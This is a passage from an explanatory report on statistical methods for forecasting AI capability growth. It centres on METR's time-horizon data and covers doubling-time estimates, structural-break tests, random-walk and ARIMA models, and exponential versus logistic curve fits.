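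Errors that affect some models more than others change the estimated growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference probably arose because the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take set the times for easy ones too low. They put easy problems at under 15 minutes, but four that METR timed took between 8 and 84 minutes. This error shortened the horizons of weaker models most. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified.

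### Doubling times for different periods

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. With the revised task suite, METR estimated 196 days for the full series, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

Three doubling-time estimates from later in 2026 are near four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

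| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4x | 12x |
| Full series, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6x | 13x |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6x | 21x |
| 2024 models, original tasks | 143 days | 5.9x | 34x |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9x | 48x |
| Later readings, 2026 | about 4 months | 8x | 64x |
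| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17x | about 290x |

The interval of 166 to 240 days excludes every estimate in the table of 165 days or less. Those estimates are still compatible with the interval, because METR calculated it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. It shows how the 207-day figure might have changed with different tasks, but not with a different starting year.

The rows differ in task set as well as period. Since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on the revised ones. The two fits use slightly different sets of models, but much of the change must come from the new measurements. The new trend is also slightly less straight, with a lower R².

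Some of the faster growth since 2023 may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, because a fit that starts in 2023 or 2024 begins inside it.

Forecasters have to choose a rate anyway. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of 22 hours at the end of 2026, 131 days gives 45 hours, and 89 days gives 122 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, gives a long-run projection of a little under 20 hours but raises the median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. That is still much closer to the long-run projection than to either projection from the faster recent rates.

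*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on the January update, gives more weight to recent models. Growth of 10x a year means doubling every 110 days, which falls between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. According to the commentary, METR's early suggestion of a speed-up rested on only six data points. The commentary's author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

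### Testing for a structural break

If growth really sped up in 2024, a single line through the whole series describes neither period well. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. The simplest way to model it is to fit one line to the data before the break and another to the data after it.

When the analyst has chosen the date in advance, the standard check is the Chow test. The analyst fits one line to all *n* models and calls its sum of squared residuals S₁, then fits two lines and calls their combined sum S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than chance would explain:

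F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (*n* − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second height and a second slope. If there are 12 models, S₁ is 6 and S₂ is 2.5, then F is 5.6. Without a break, F would exceed about 4.5 only 5% of the time, so this result would count as statistically significant.

Usually, though, the analyst picks the date after looking at the chart, or has a program try every date and keep the best. The more dates are considered, the more likely it is that one will look like a break by chance. If an analyst ran ten independent tests at the 5% level on data with no break, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%.

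The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for the search by comparing the largest F with a higher threshold. For a large sample, searching the middle 70% of the dates raises the threshold from about 3 to about 6, so the result in the example would no longer pass. With only a dozen models, simulating the threshold is safer. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series with no break and a realistic amount of noise, searches each one in the same way, and checks whether the real F is larger than the largest F from at least 95% of them.

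### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The best-known estimate of a break in the trend comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the leading score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dates it to October 2024.

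Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, looked for a break in their own version of the data. They fitted two connected lines, with a program choosing the date where the lines meet. It chose April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95. They had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a factor of 2, so this increase fell just short.

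Ho and colleagues also measured how often the method raises a false alarm. In artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. When the growth rate did double, the method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. The researchers therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The April 2024 date alone is weak evidence that anything changed that month.

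The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Epoch AI's data before the break start in December 2021, and it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the earlier rate had been 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration would be 50% rather than about 90%. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* acknowledges that a single break is a simplification, since real accelerations may be more gradual. A program that fits a single break will return one date even if growth sped up steadily over several years.

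Identifying a cause independently of the fitted date would strengthen the case for a speed-up. Epoch AI points to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing matches only roughly, because Ho and colleagues place the break several months before reasoning models became common. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of the four capability measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best.

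These measures aren't independent, since they test many of the same models and often similar skills. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that models partly shape which benchmarks exist, and gives the 2024 acceleration as an example. If so, agreement between two indices is weaker evidence than it seems.

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't tell whether the faster trend was noise. They called for a formal test of whether the slope had changed.

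Later models make it possible to check the speed-up without searching over dates. In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its newest model, METR raised the possibility that the doubling time had fallen to about four months. Starting from that model's 60-minute time horizon, a doubling time of 207 days predicts 150 minutes by late November 2025, and a doubling time of four months predicts about 280. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The March 2026 correction lowered estimates by at most 20%, and a reduction of that size would leave 256 minutes, still much closer to the faster prediction. This is only one model, but its result makes it less likely that the speed-up was pure noise.

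### Which models enter the fit

Most published trends use only frontier models, those that were the best available at release. Under a strict version of this rule, a model counts only if it beats every earlier score. Poleg, a commentator, charts METR's results this way for 26 models up to April 2026. He lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, so the newest models hardly changed either figure.

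Keeping only record-setting models makes sense for measuring what the best systems can do. If every model counted, a burst of small, cheap models would pull the trend down even while the leading systems kept improving. But the rule leaves few data points, and a model whose horizon METR overestimates is more likely to set a record. The next model then has to beat an inflated score. If the errors are larger for recent models, as they are when horizons approach the limit of the task suite, the slope will be too steep.

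The series also has gaps because METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release. If a skipped model would have set a record, the chart shows the frontier reaching that level later than it did.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where the measurements become unreliable. This keeps bad data out of the fit, but it can bias the slope downward. If two new models both have true horizons of 16 hours and METR measures one at 13 and the other at 20, the fit includes only the lower measurement.

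The same paper fits one line starting in 2019 and another starting in 2023, and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for each milestone. METR instead resamples tasks and attempts to get its interval for the 207-day trend. Each kind of interval leaves out the uncertainty that the other measures, so their widths aren't directly comparable.

O'Neill and colleagues based their projection to 2030 on a more unusual selection, the ten models in METR's file of 32 that have "gpt" in their names. They fitted a line to those models' 80% horizons. The selection excludes every Claude model and OpenAI's own o1 and o3. It also excludes GPT-3, which METR tested under the name davinci-002, but includes gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model that was not OpenAI's most capable.

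The trend through the ten models had a doubling time of about seven months, compared with 6.8 months for all 32. The odd selection made almost no difference because the ten include GPT-2 from February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, which are at the two ends of the full series, where a model has the most influence on the slope.

The starting year would have mattered far more. Between November 2025 and the end of 2030, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 440. METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023, estimated for the 50% horizon, would multiply it by nearly 20,000.

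## What do time-series models add to a straight trend line?

A line fitted to the logarithms of a series gives a growth rate, but it doesn't show how far future values are likely to be from the line, or whether a series that rises above the line will return to it. To predict these, forecasters need a time-series model, which is an explicit assumption about how each value depends on earlier ones.

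Suppose a developer releases a model with twice the time horizon that the trend predicts. One forecaster attributes the jump to luck or measurement error and expects the next models to be close to the old line. Another thinks developers can build on whatever produced the jump, so she expects later models to stay at twice the old trend. Even if they agree on the growth rate, their forecasts for the following year differ by a factor of two.

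### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out both views as equations for the logarithm of a technology's cost. The same equations work for any series that grows or shrinks exponentially:

fixed line: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ

Here y is the log value, μ is the average change per step and e is a random shock. On the first view, a shock affects only its own period, and later values still scatter around the same line. On the second, each value starts from the previous one, so the current value includes every past shock.

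To forecast *h* steps ahead, a forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line extends it, while one who assumes a random walk adds *h* times the average past step to the latest value. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the values in between cancel when the steps are added up. If the random walk is right, the two-point estimate is therefore the right way to estimate a growth rate, and the values in between only help estimate the size of the shocks.

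The variance of the forecast error also differs:

fixed line: σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²]

random walk: σ² × (h + h²/m)

In both formulas, σ² is the variance of a single shock. In the first, *n* is the number of data points, x₀ is the date being forecast and x̄ is the average date in the data. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new value, and the other two terms come from errors in the line's estimated height and slope. With plenty of data, those two terms are nearly zero, and the uncertainty hardly grows as the forecast extends further ahead.

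In the second formula, *m* is the number of past steps. The *h* term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The *h*²/*m* term comes from having to estimate the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far forward as the data go back. With ten past steps, the error variance is 1.1σ² one step ahead and 20σ² ten steps ahead.

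In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) projected the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, after several years in which expensive materials had pushed costs up. They forecast from the trend line, so the projected cost drops sharply in the first year. A random walk would have started from the high 2009 cost. They used the line because earlier researchers had done so and because it made the errors more stable. Farmer and Lafond later found that starting from the latest value gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

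### Both intervals for METR's time horizons

For the four models from METR's January 2026 update used earlier to illustrate regression, the fitted line has a doubling time of 152 days, and the random walk's drift corresponds to almost the same doubling time, 151 days.

Because models come out at irregular intervals, the random walk calculation assumes that the variance of a shock is proportional to the time it covers. With *h* measured in years, *m* is replaced by the 2.7 years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first and last of the four models. The typical scatter around the line is 0.41 doublings, and the typical shock over one year of the random walk is 0.87 doublings.

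The table gives 80% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the future value with 80% probability if the model is right.

| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixed line (80% interval) | Random walk (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.4 hours (3.8 to 14.5) | 8.1 hours (4.5 to 14.6) |
| 1 year | 26 hours (12 to 56) | 28 hours (7.5 to 107) |
| 2 years | 137 hours (53 to 359) | 151 hours (18 to 1,258) |

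The central forecasts of the fixed line and the random walk stay close together. At three months, the random walk has a slightly narrower interval because it starts from the latest measurement. After two years, the top of its interval is about 70 times the bottom, compared with about 7 times for the fixed line. In working time, the random walk's interval then runs from a little over two days to more than seven months.

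Both intervals are wide partly because there are only four data points. With so few, an 80% interval extends 1.89 standard errors either side of the forecast, compared with 1.28 in a large sample. A 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors, which means the random walk's two-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of 126 in either direction. The jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took 164 days, accounts for 83% of the estimated variance of the shocks.

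The lower limits at three months are also too low, because they are below the 5.3 hours that METR had already measured for Claude Opus 4.5, and a series of records can't fall. Both formulas assume that shocks are as likely to be negative as positive, which isn't true of a series that includes only frontier models.

Measurement error complicates the comparison further. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its earlier task suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for this one data point spans 3.5 doublings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR treats these estimated horizons as exact when it fits its trend.

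Errors shared by all AI models again do little harm, but an error specific to one AI model is worse for the random walk, which treats it as permanent progress. If METR overestimates Claude Opus 4.5 by half a doubling, the forecast starts half a doubling too high and the estimated drift is also too high, so the forecast is about 0.7 doublings too high after one year and 0.9 after two. The error also makes the step before that model look too large and the step after it too small, so the estimated shocks are larger than the real ones.

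### Why a test can't usually decide between them

Statisticians call a series in which shocks never fade a series with a unit root. The standard check is the Dickey–Fuller test, which in this case fits the equation

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + bt + γyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If γ is zero, the current level does not affect the next change, as in a random walk with drift. If γ is negative, a series above its trend tends to grow more slowly until it returns to the trend. With γ = −0.3, for example, 30% of any gap disappears at each step, and about half of it is gone after two steps.

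The test's null hypothesis is a random walk, which it rejects only if the estimate of γ is far enough below zero. Random walks often look as if they return to a trend over short periods, so the threshold is strict. With 15 points, the estimate has to be about 3.8 standard errors below zero, compared with about 2 in an ordinary regression.

If the series does return to its trend, with γ = −0.3, a rough formula gives a standard error of √(0.51/15), or 0.18, for 15 points. The true γ is then only 1.6 standard errors below zero, so the test will usually fail to reject the false random-walk hypothesis. By the same rough formula, an analyst would need 60 or 70 points for an even chance of rejecting it.

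Twice as many models from the same six years would add little, because the test depends on seeing whether the series returns to its trend after departing from it, and that takes time. A change in the growth rate also causes problems, because a series that follows one line until 2024 and a steeper one afterward can easily be mistaken for a random walk.

Farmer and Lafond concluded that unit-root tests would be ineffective because most of their series had only 15 or 20 points, so they compared forecast accuracy across many technologies instead. Someone forecasting AI from a single series can't do this, and has to choose a model on other grounds or show the results from both models.

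### What each model assumes about the slope

The fixed line and the random walk with drift both assume that the underlying growth rate never changes. Other standard models allow it to change.

Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series as a weighted average of past values, with the most recent weighted most heavily. In its simplest form, the new level is α times the latest value plus (1 − α) times the old level, where α is between 0 and 1. The forecast is flat, so this version suits series without a trend. Holt's method adds a slope, smooths it in the same way, and projects the latest slope forward indefinitely.

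A damped trend is Holt's method with a slope that shrinks. Each step ahead uses only a fraction φ of the slope in the step before, so the forecast is

level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 512x in three years, or nine doublings. Damping the trend with φ = 0.9 per four-month step reduces this to 5.5 doublings, or about 46x. The damped forecast never exceeds 512x, however far it is extended, so even a φ that seems close to 1 implies a ceiling.

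ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are a large family with three settings, written ARIMA(*p*, *d*, *q*). *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that *d* is the number of times the analyst takes differences between successive values. The model then predicts the differenced series from its last *p* values and last *q* forecast errors. With one difference and a constant, growth returns in the long run to a fixed average rate. With two differences, the growth rate wanders, with no fixed average to return to. The random walk with drift is ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, and many exponential smoothing methods also have an ARIMA equivalent.

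The local linear trend model is the most general of the group. It has a hidden level and a hidden slope, and it allows three kinds of randomness:

measured value = level + measurement noise

new level = old level + old slope + level shock

new slope = old slope + slope shock

The local linear trend model reduces to the fixed line if it has no level or slope shocks, and to the random walk with drift if it has no measurement noise or slope shocks. Slope shocks distinguish it from both because they change the growth rate permanently. A lasting acceleration in 2024 would be a slope shock. The contribution of these shocks to the forecast variance grows roughly with the cube of the forecast distance, so looking twice as far ahead multiplies that contribution by about eight.

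| Model | Where the forecast starts | Future slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | On the fitted line | Constant, estimated from all the data |
| Random walk with drift | Latest value | Constant, the average past step |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Smoothed level | Zero |
| Holt's method | Smoothed level | Latest slope, continued indefinitely |
| Damped trend | Smoothed level | Latest slope, shrinking toward zero |
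| Local linear trend | Estimated level | Latest slope in the central forecast, but free to change either way |

The local linear trend suits AI data in principle, because it distinguishes measurement error, real jumps and changes in the growth rate. But a dozen data points are too few to estimate the variance of each reliably. An analyst could take the measurement noise from METR's published intervals, after allowing for the errors that all models share. She would still have to assume how much the growth rate varies over time, and the width of a long-range forecast interval depends mostly on that assumption.

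### What the forecasting competitions found

None of these models can be proved right for a short series, so it helps to know which have forecast well on other series. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organized competitions to test this. The organizers hold back the last values of many series, and the participants forecast them.

The first large competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Complex statistical methods were generally no more accurate than simple ones. The tests mentioned at the start, in which damped trends beat linear ones, used series from the same collection. Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, concludes from this and other research that a method should be no more complex than necessary. He adds that complexity leads to mistakes, citing a count of 23 books and articles with errors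 in their formulas for exponential smoothing, one of the easier methods.

The third competition, published in 2000, covered 3,003 series. The Theta method, then new, did especially well. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that it amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a drift of half the slope of a fitted line, so its forecasts rise or fall half as fast as that line.

Complex methods did better in later rounds. The fourth competition had 100,000 series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. Machine learning did best in the fifth competition, on Walmart sales, but entrants could learn from tens of thousands of closely related series. Someone forecasting METR's time horizon has one series of just over a dozen frontier models,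 which is much closer to the conditions in which simple methods did well.

The case for damping AI trends is less clear. Most of the competition series were sales, output, prices and populations, where a burst of growth often fades within a few years. Hardly any grew severalfold every year for six years. Armstrong also warns that extrapolation ignores what experts know and is risky when they have reason to expect the trend to change. A forecaster who believes a shortage of power or money will slow AI has a reason to damp the trend, but also listing the shortage as an event would count its effect twice.

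### Forecast errors for other technologies

The costs of other technologies are probably a better comparison, since many have changed exponentially for decades. Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested six proposed laws by fitting each to the data up to some past year and scoring its forecasts for later years.

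Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time, while Wright's law makes it fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. For every law, errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon, and the square root of the log error rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A law that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

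The two laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls 20% over the same period. Moore's law then predicts a 20% fall every two years and Wright's law predicts a 20% fall with every doubling, so their forecasts are the same. The forecasts differ only if production starts growing at a different rate. If it starts doubling every four years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall half as fast on a log scale, while Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall every two years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws err in the same direction and by a similar amount. A trend in AI capability fitted against release dates has the same weakness as Moore's law, because it can't show what would happen if developers' inputs grew more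 slowly.

Farmer and Lafond used a similar collection to check whether the random walk's formula predicts the size of forecast errors. They kept the 53 technologies, out of 66, whose costs had clearly fallen. They took six years of data at a time, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. To pool the errors across technologies, they divided each one by that technology's recent volatility.

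Errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain this with momentum, in which a shock in one year continues into the next:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a constant. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well, meaning that a surprise fall in cost is followed a year later by a further fall 63% as large. Estimating θ directly from the individual series gave only about 0.25, so the explanation wasn't fully confirmed. Part of the momentum may also come from the use of yearly averages. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, making a large step likely to be followed by a small one. AI forecasters therefore shouldn't simply adopt the 0.63 value.

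Their forecast for solar panels shows how much momentum can matter. The price was 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. They put the chance of a higher price in 2030 at about 5%. With the same inputs but no momentum, the formula gives about 1%.

They also found that using more history, up to 16 years of changes, made the forecasts more accurate, so old data remained informative about growth rates. This gives AI forecasters a reason not to rely only on the most recent points, although evidence of a break in a particular series can outweigh it. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which mildly supports damping.

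Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, yearly volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. METR's four models improved at a rate of about 1.66 a year, so the formula would give a volatility of about 1.3, but the volatility estimated from the four models is 0.6. Either time horizons grow unusually smoothly or the random-walk intervals in the table are too narrow. This is only a rough check, because no technology in the sample improved nearly that fast and a time horizon isn't a cost.

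The sample probably makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which had improved, and removed 13, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to leave out. AI indicators have the same problem, because analysts mostly choose to follow the ones that are growing.

### Time-series models fitted to AI data

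Formal time-series models of AI indicators appear to be rare. METR, O'Neill and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues all project with straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian use much more elaborate statistics, but only to estimate each system's horizon.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, gives intervals for future dates. With a linear trend, it estimates a 95% probability that systems reach a one-month horizon between March 2028 and May 2029. With a quadratic trend, the average date is ten months earlier. Each interval excludes uncertainty about which curve is right.

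*Code, Capital, and Clusters* (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026), a paper on British AI companies, comes closer to standard econometric practice. It fits ARIMA, Theta, exponential smoothing and a fourth method to yearly counts for 2000–2024, using 2020–2024 to tune the models. It sets the intervals by conformal prediction, which bases their width on past forecast errors instead of assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The paper projects 4,651 companies and universities by 2030, with a 95% interval of 4,323 to 4,979.

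The result also shows how a formal model can go wrong. The total includes dissolved organizations and had already reached 4,392 in 2024, so it can't fall to 4,323, the bottom of the interval. The interval for the share of organizations that dissolve each year also starts at an impossible value, below zero. The central projection adds about 43 organizations a year, although 219 registered in 2024 alone. Registrations had been declining, but even if they kept declining at their average rate since 2020, about 800 more organizations would register by 2030, which would put the total above the top of the interval.

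Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, gave 19 open language models questions from successive years and months and tried to predict each model's accuracy on the next period's questions using time-series methods. Using the latest score as the forecast (a random walk without drift) reduced the average error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data, compared with averaging all past scores. On monthly data, ARIMA, simple exponential smoothing, a damped trend, a straight line and the pretrained forecasting model Chronos-2 all had lower average errors than the random walk.

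So shocks in these series last, at least partly, and methods that blend old and new scores can forecast better than the latest score alone. However, the language models never changed. The series track changes in the questions and may behave little like progress at the frontier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods. It recommends bringing in econometricians and other specialists, and building monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Econometricians could quickly improve the prediction intervals on published baselines, most of which assume a fixed line. They would have more trouble choosing between a fixed line and a random walk, because that requires a longer record than any measure of AI agents' abilities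 yet has.

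## Can the data show whether growth is exponential, accelerating or levelling off?

The growth rate could stay constant on average, keep rising, or fall until growth stops at a ceiling. These possibilities can look almost the same over a few years of data but lead to very different forecasts.

### Three growth curves

In these formulas, *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time since the start of the projection.

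exponential: *h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

superexponential: *h* = *h*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^*k*

logistic: *h* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

An exponential curve starts at *h*₀ and has a constant doubling time *d*, while a superexponential curve has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The superexponential version above is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity at a finite time *T*. A milder version adds a squared term to the straight line that an exponential curve makes on a log chart (log *h* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², with *c* > 0). Its growth keeps speeding up, but the horizon is finite on every date.

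A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, has a ceiling *K*. It climbs faster and faster until the inflection point *m*, where it reaches half of *K*, and then flattens out. On a log chart, an exponential curve is straight, a superexponential curve bends upward and a logistic curve bends downward.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Long before the inflection point, the term e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)) is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 hardly changes the logistic formula:

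*h* ≈ *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *m*))

This is an exponential curve with a doubling time of ln 2 / *r*. The exact ratio of the logistic curve to this exponential is 1 − *h*/*K*, so the logistic curve is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. The gap reaches a factor of two, about the margin of error for one of METR's horizons, only at the inflection point.

Early data also can't separate the ceiling from the date of the inflection. Doubling *K* and moving *m* one doubling time later leaves the approximate formula unchanged. Suppose horizons double every four months. One forecaster predicts a ceiling of 100 hours, and another predicts a ceiling of 1,600 hours with an inflection 16 months later. When the horizon is 5 hours, the first curve is 5% below the exponential and the second is 0.3% below it. METR would need far more precise measurements to tell which forecaster is right.

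Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) declined to estimate a ceiling for this reason in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of METR's original paper. They wrote that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". With only 11 frontier models, they also expected any curve with more parameters than an exponential to overfit.

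### If each doubling takes less time than the last

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all of them, however many there are, is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The total is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so a 5% reduction gives 80 months and a 20% reduction gives 20. A 10% reduction gives the hyperbolic curve from above, with *T* at 40 months and *k* at about 6.6.

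| Time from the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 1 year | 8x | 10x |
| 2 years | 64x | 415x |
| 3 years | 512x | 3.8 million x |

After a year, the curves differ by about 30%, which is well within METR's margin of error. By the time the difference is obvious, more than half of the accelerating curve's 40 months have passed.

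Measurement errors can also make a steady trend appear to bend. For example, three models released a year apart might have true horizons of 15 minutes, 2 hours and 16 hours. Each gap is three doublings, so growth is steady at one doubling every four months. If METR measured the last model at 32 hours, growth would seem to have sped up to a doubling every three months. If it measured 8 hours, growth would seem to have slowed to a doubling every six months.

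Averaging over many models reduces this problem only if their errors are independent. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that human completion times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. METR acknowledges that if those estimates are wrong in the same direction, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, meaning that no task would be too long for it. If so, growth in time horizons must become superexponential at some point. The AI Futures Project makes a related observation about people: a good coder can write both short and long programs, while a poor coder can write neither. Neither argument establishes when growth would accelerate, but the exact form of the acceleration can move the arrival of fully automated coding in the AI Futures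 Project's model between 2028 and 2050.

### Comparing AI systems with METR's human testers

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent analysis of METR's data, proposes a measure that could reach infinity sooner. It takes the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR hired to attempt the same tasks. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so one can fit a success curve to them too, with its own 50% horizon and slope β. Setting the two curves equal gives the task length *t* at which they cross:

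log *t* = (β_AI × log *h*_AI − β_human × log *h*_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it remains more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. If AI systems' success rates came to fall with task length only as steeply as human ones, this crossing point would go to infinity, and the AI system would be more reliable than the testers at every length. The ordinary 50% horizon becomes infinite only if success stops declining with task length altogether, and even people succeed less often on longer tasks.

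This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual 50% horizon over the same period. The analysis compares exponential and hyperbolic fits using Akaike weights, which divide support between competing curves after penalizing extra parameters. The hyperbolic curve gets a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but 0.45 for the 50% horizon, where the exponential gets 0.55.

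The 0.99 is less decisive than it looks. The author leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the weights are sensitive to which models are included. The measure also depends on an accurate slope for each AI system, and small errors in the slopes have very large effects when the denominator is close to zero. METR (2026) found that separate slopes mostly add noise, so much of the apparent convergence with humans may not be real.

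The human testers are also a low standard. Their fitted success rate is 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on one-month tasks, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish the long ones. Under the hyperbolic fit, AI systems overtake them at every task length in September 2026. If people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, that date would move to April 2027.

### A logistic curve with its inflection in the past

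In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data support levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, so by this estimate growth had already begun to slow.

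They also offered an explanation, in which a model's horizon depends on its basic ability and, if it has been trained to reason at length, on its reasoning ability:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Fitting a logistic curve to each part puts the inflection point for base ability at November 21, 2024, and for reasoning at June 6, 2026. On this account, base models had begun to plateau as scaling became too expensive, and reasoning kept overall progress going. Once reasoning also levelled off, continued progress would require another breakthrough.

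They prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows each time a curve levels off, and stops after the last. The growth rate can only fall, so this version can't reproduce a speed-up like the one in 2024. The version they fitted to METR's data can, because reasoning adds nothing to ability until models start to use it.

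Ge and colleagues scored five curves by their mean squared error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two parts, both logistic | Passes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| Two parts, both flexible (splines) | Passes and failures on tasks | 512 |
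| Two parts, both exponential | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

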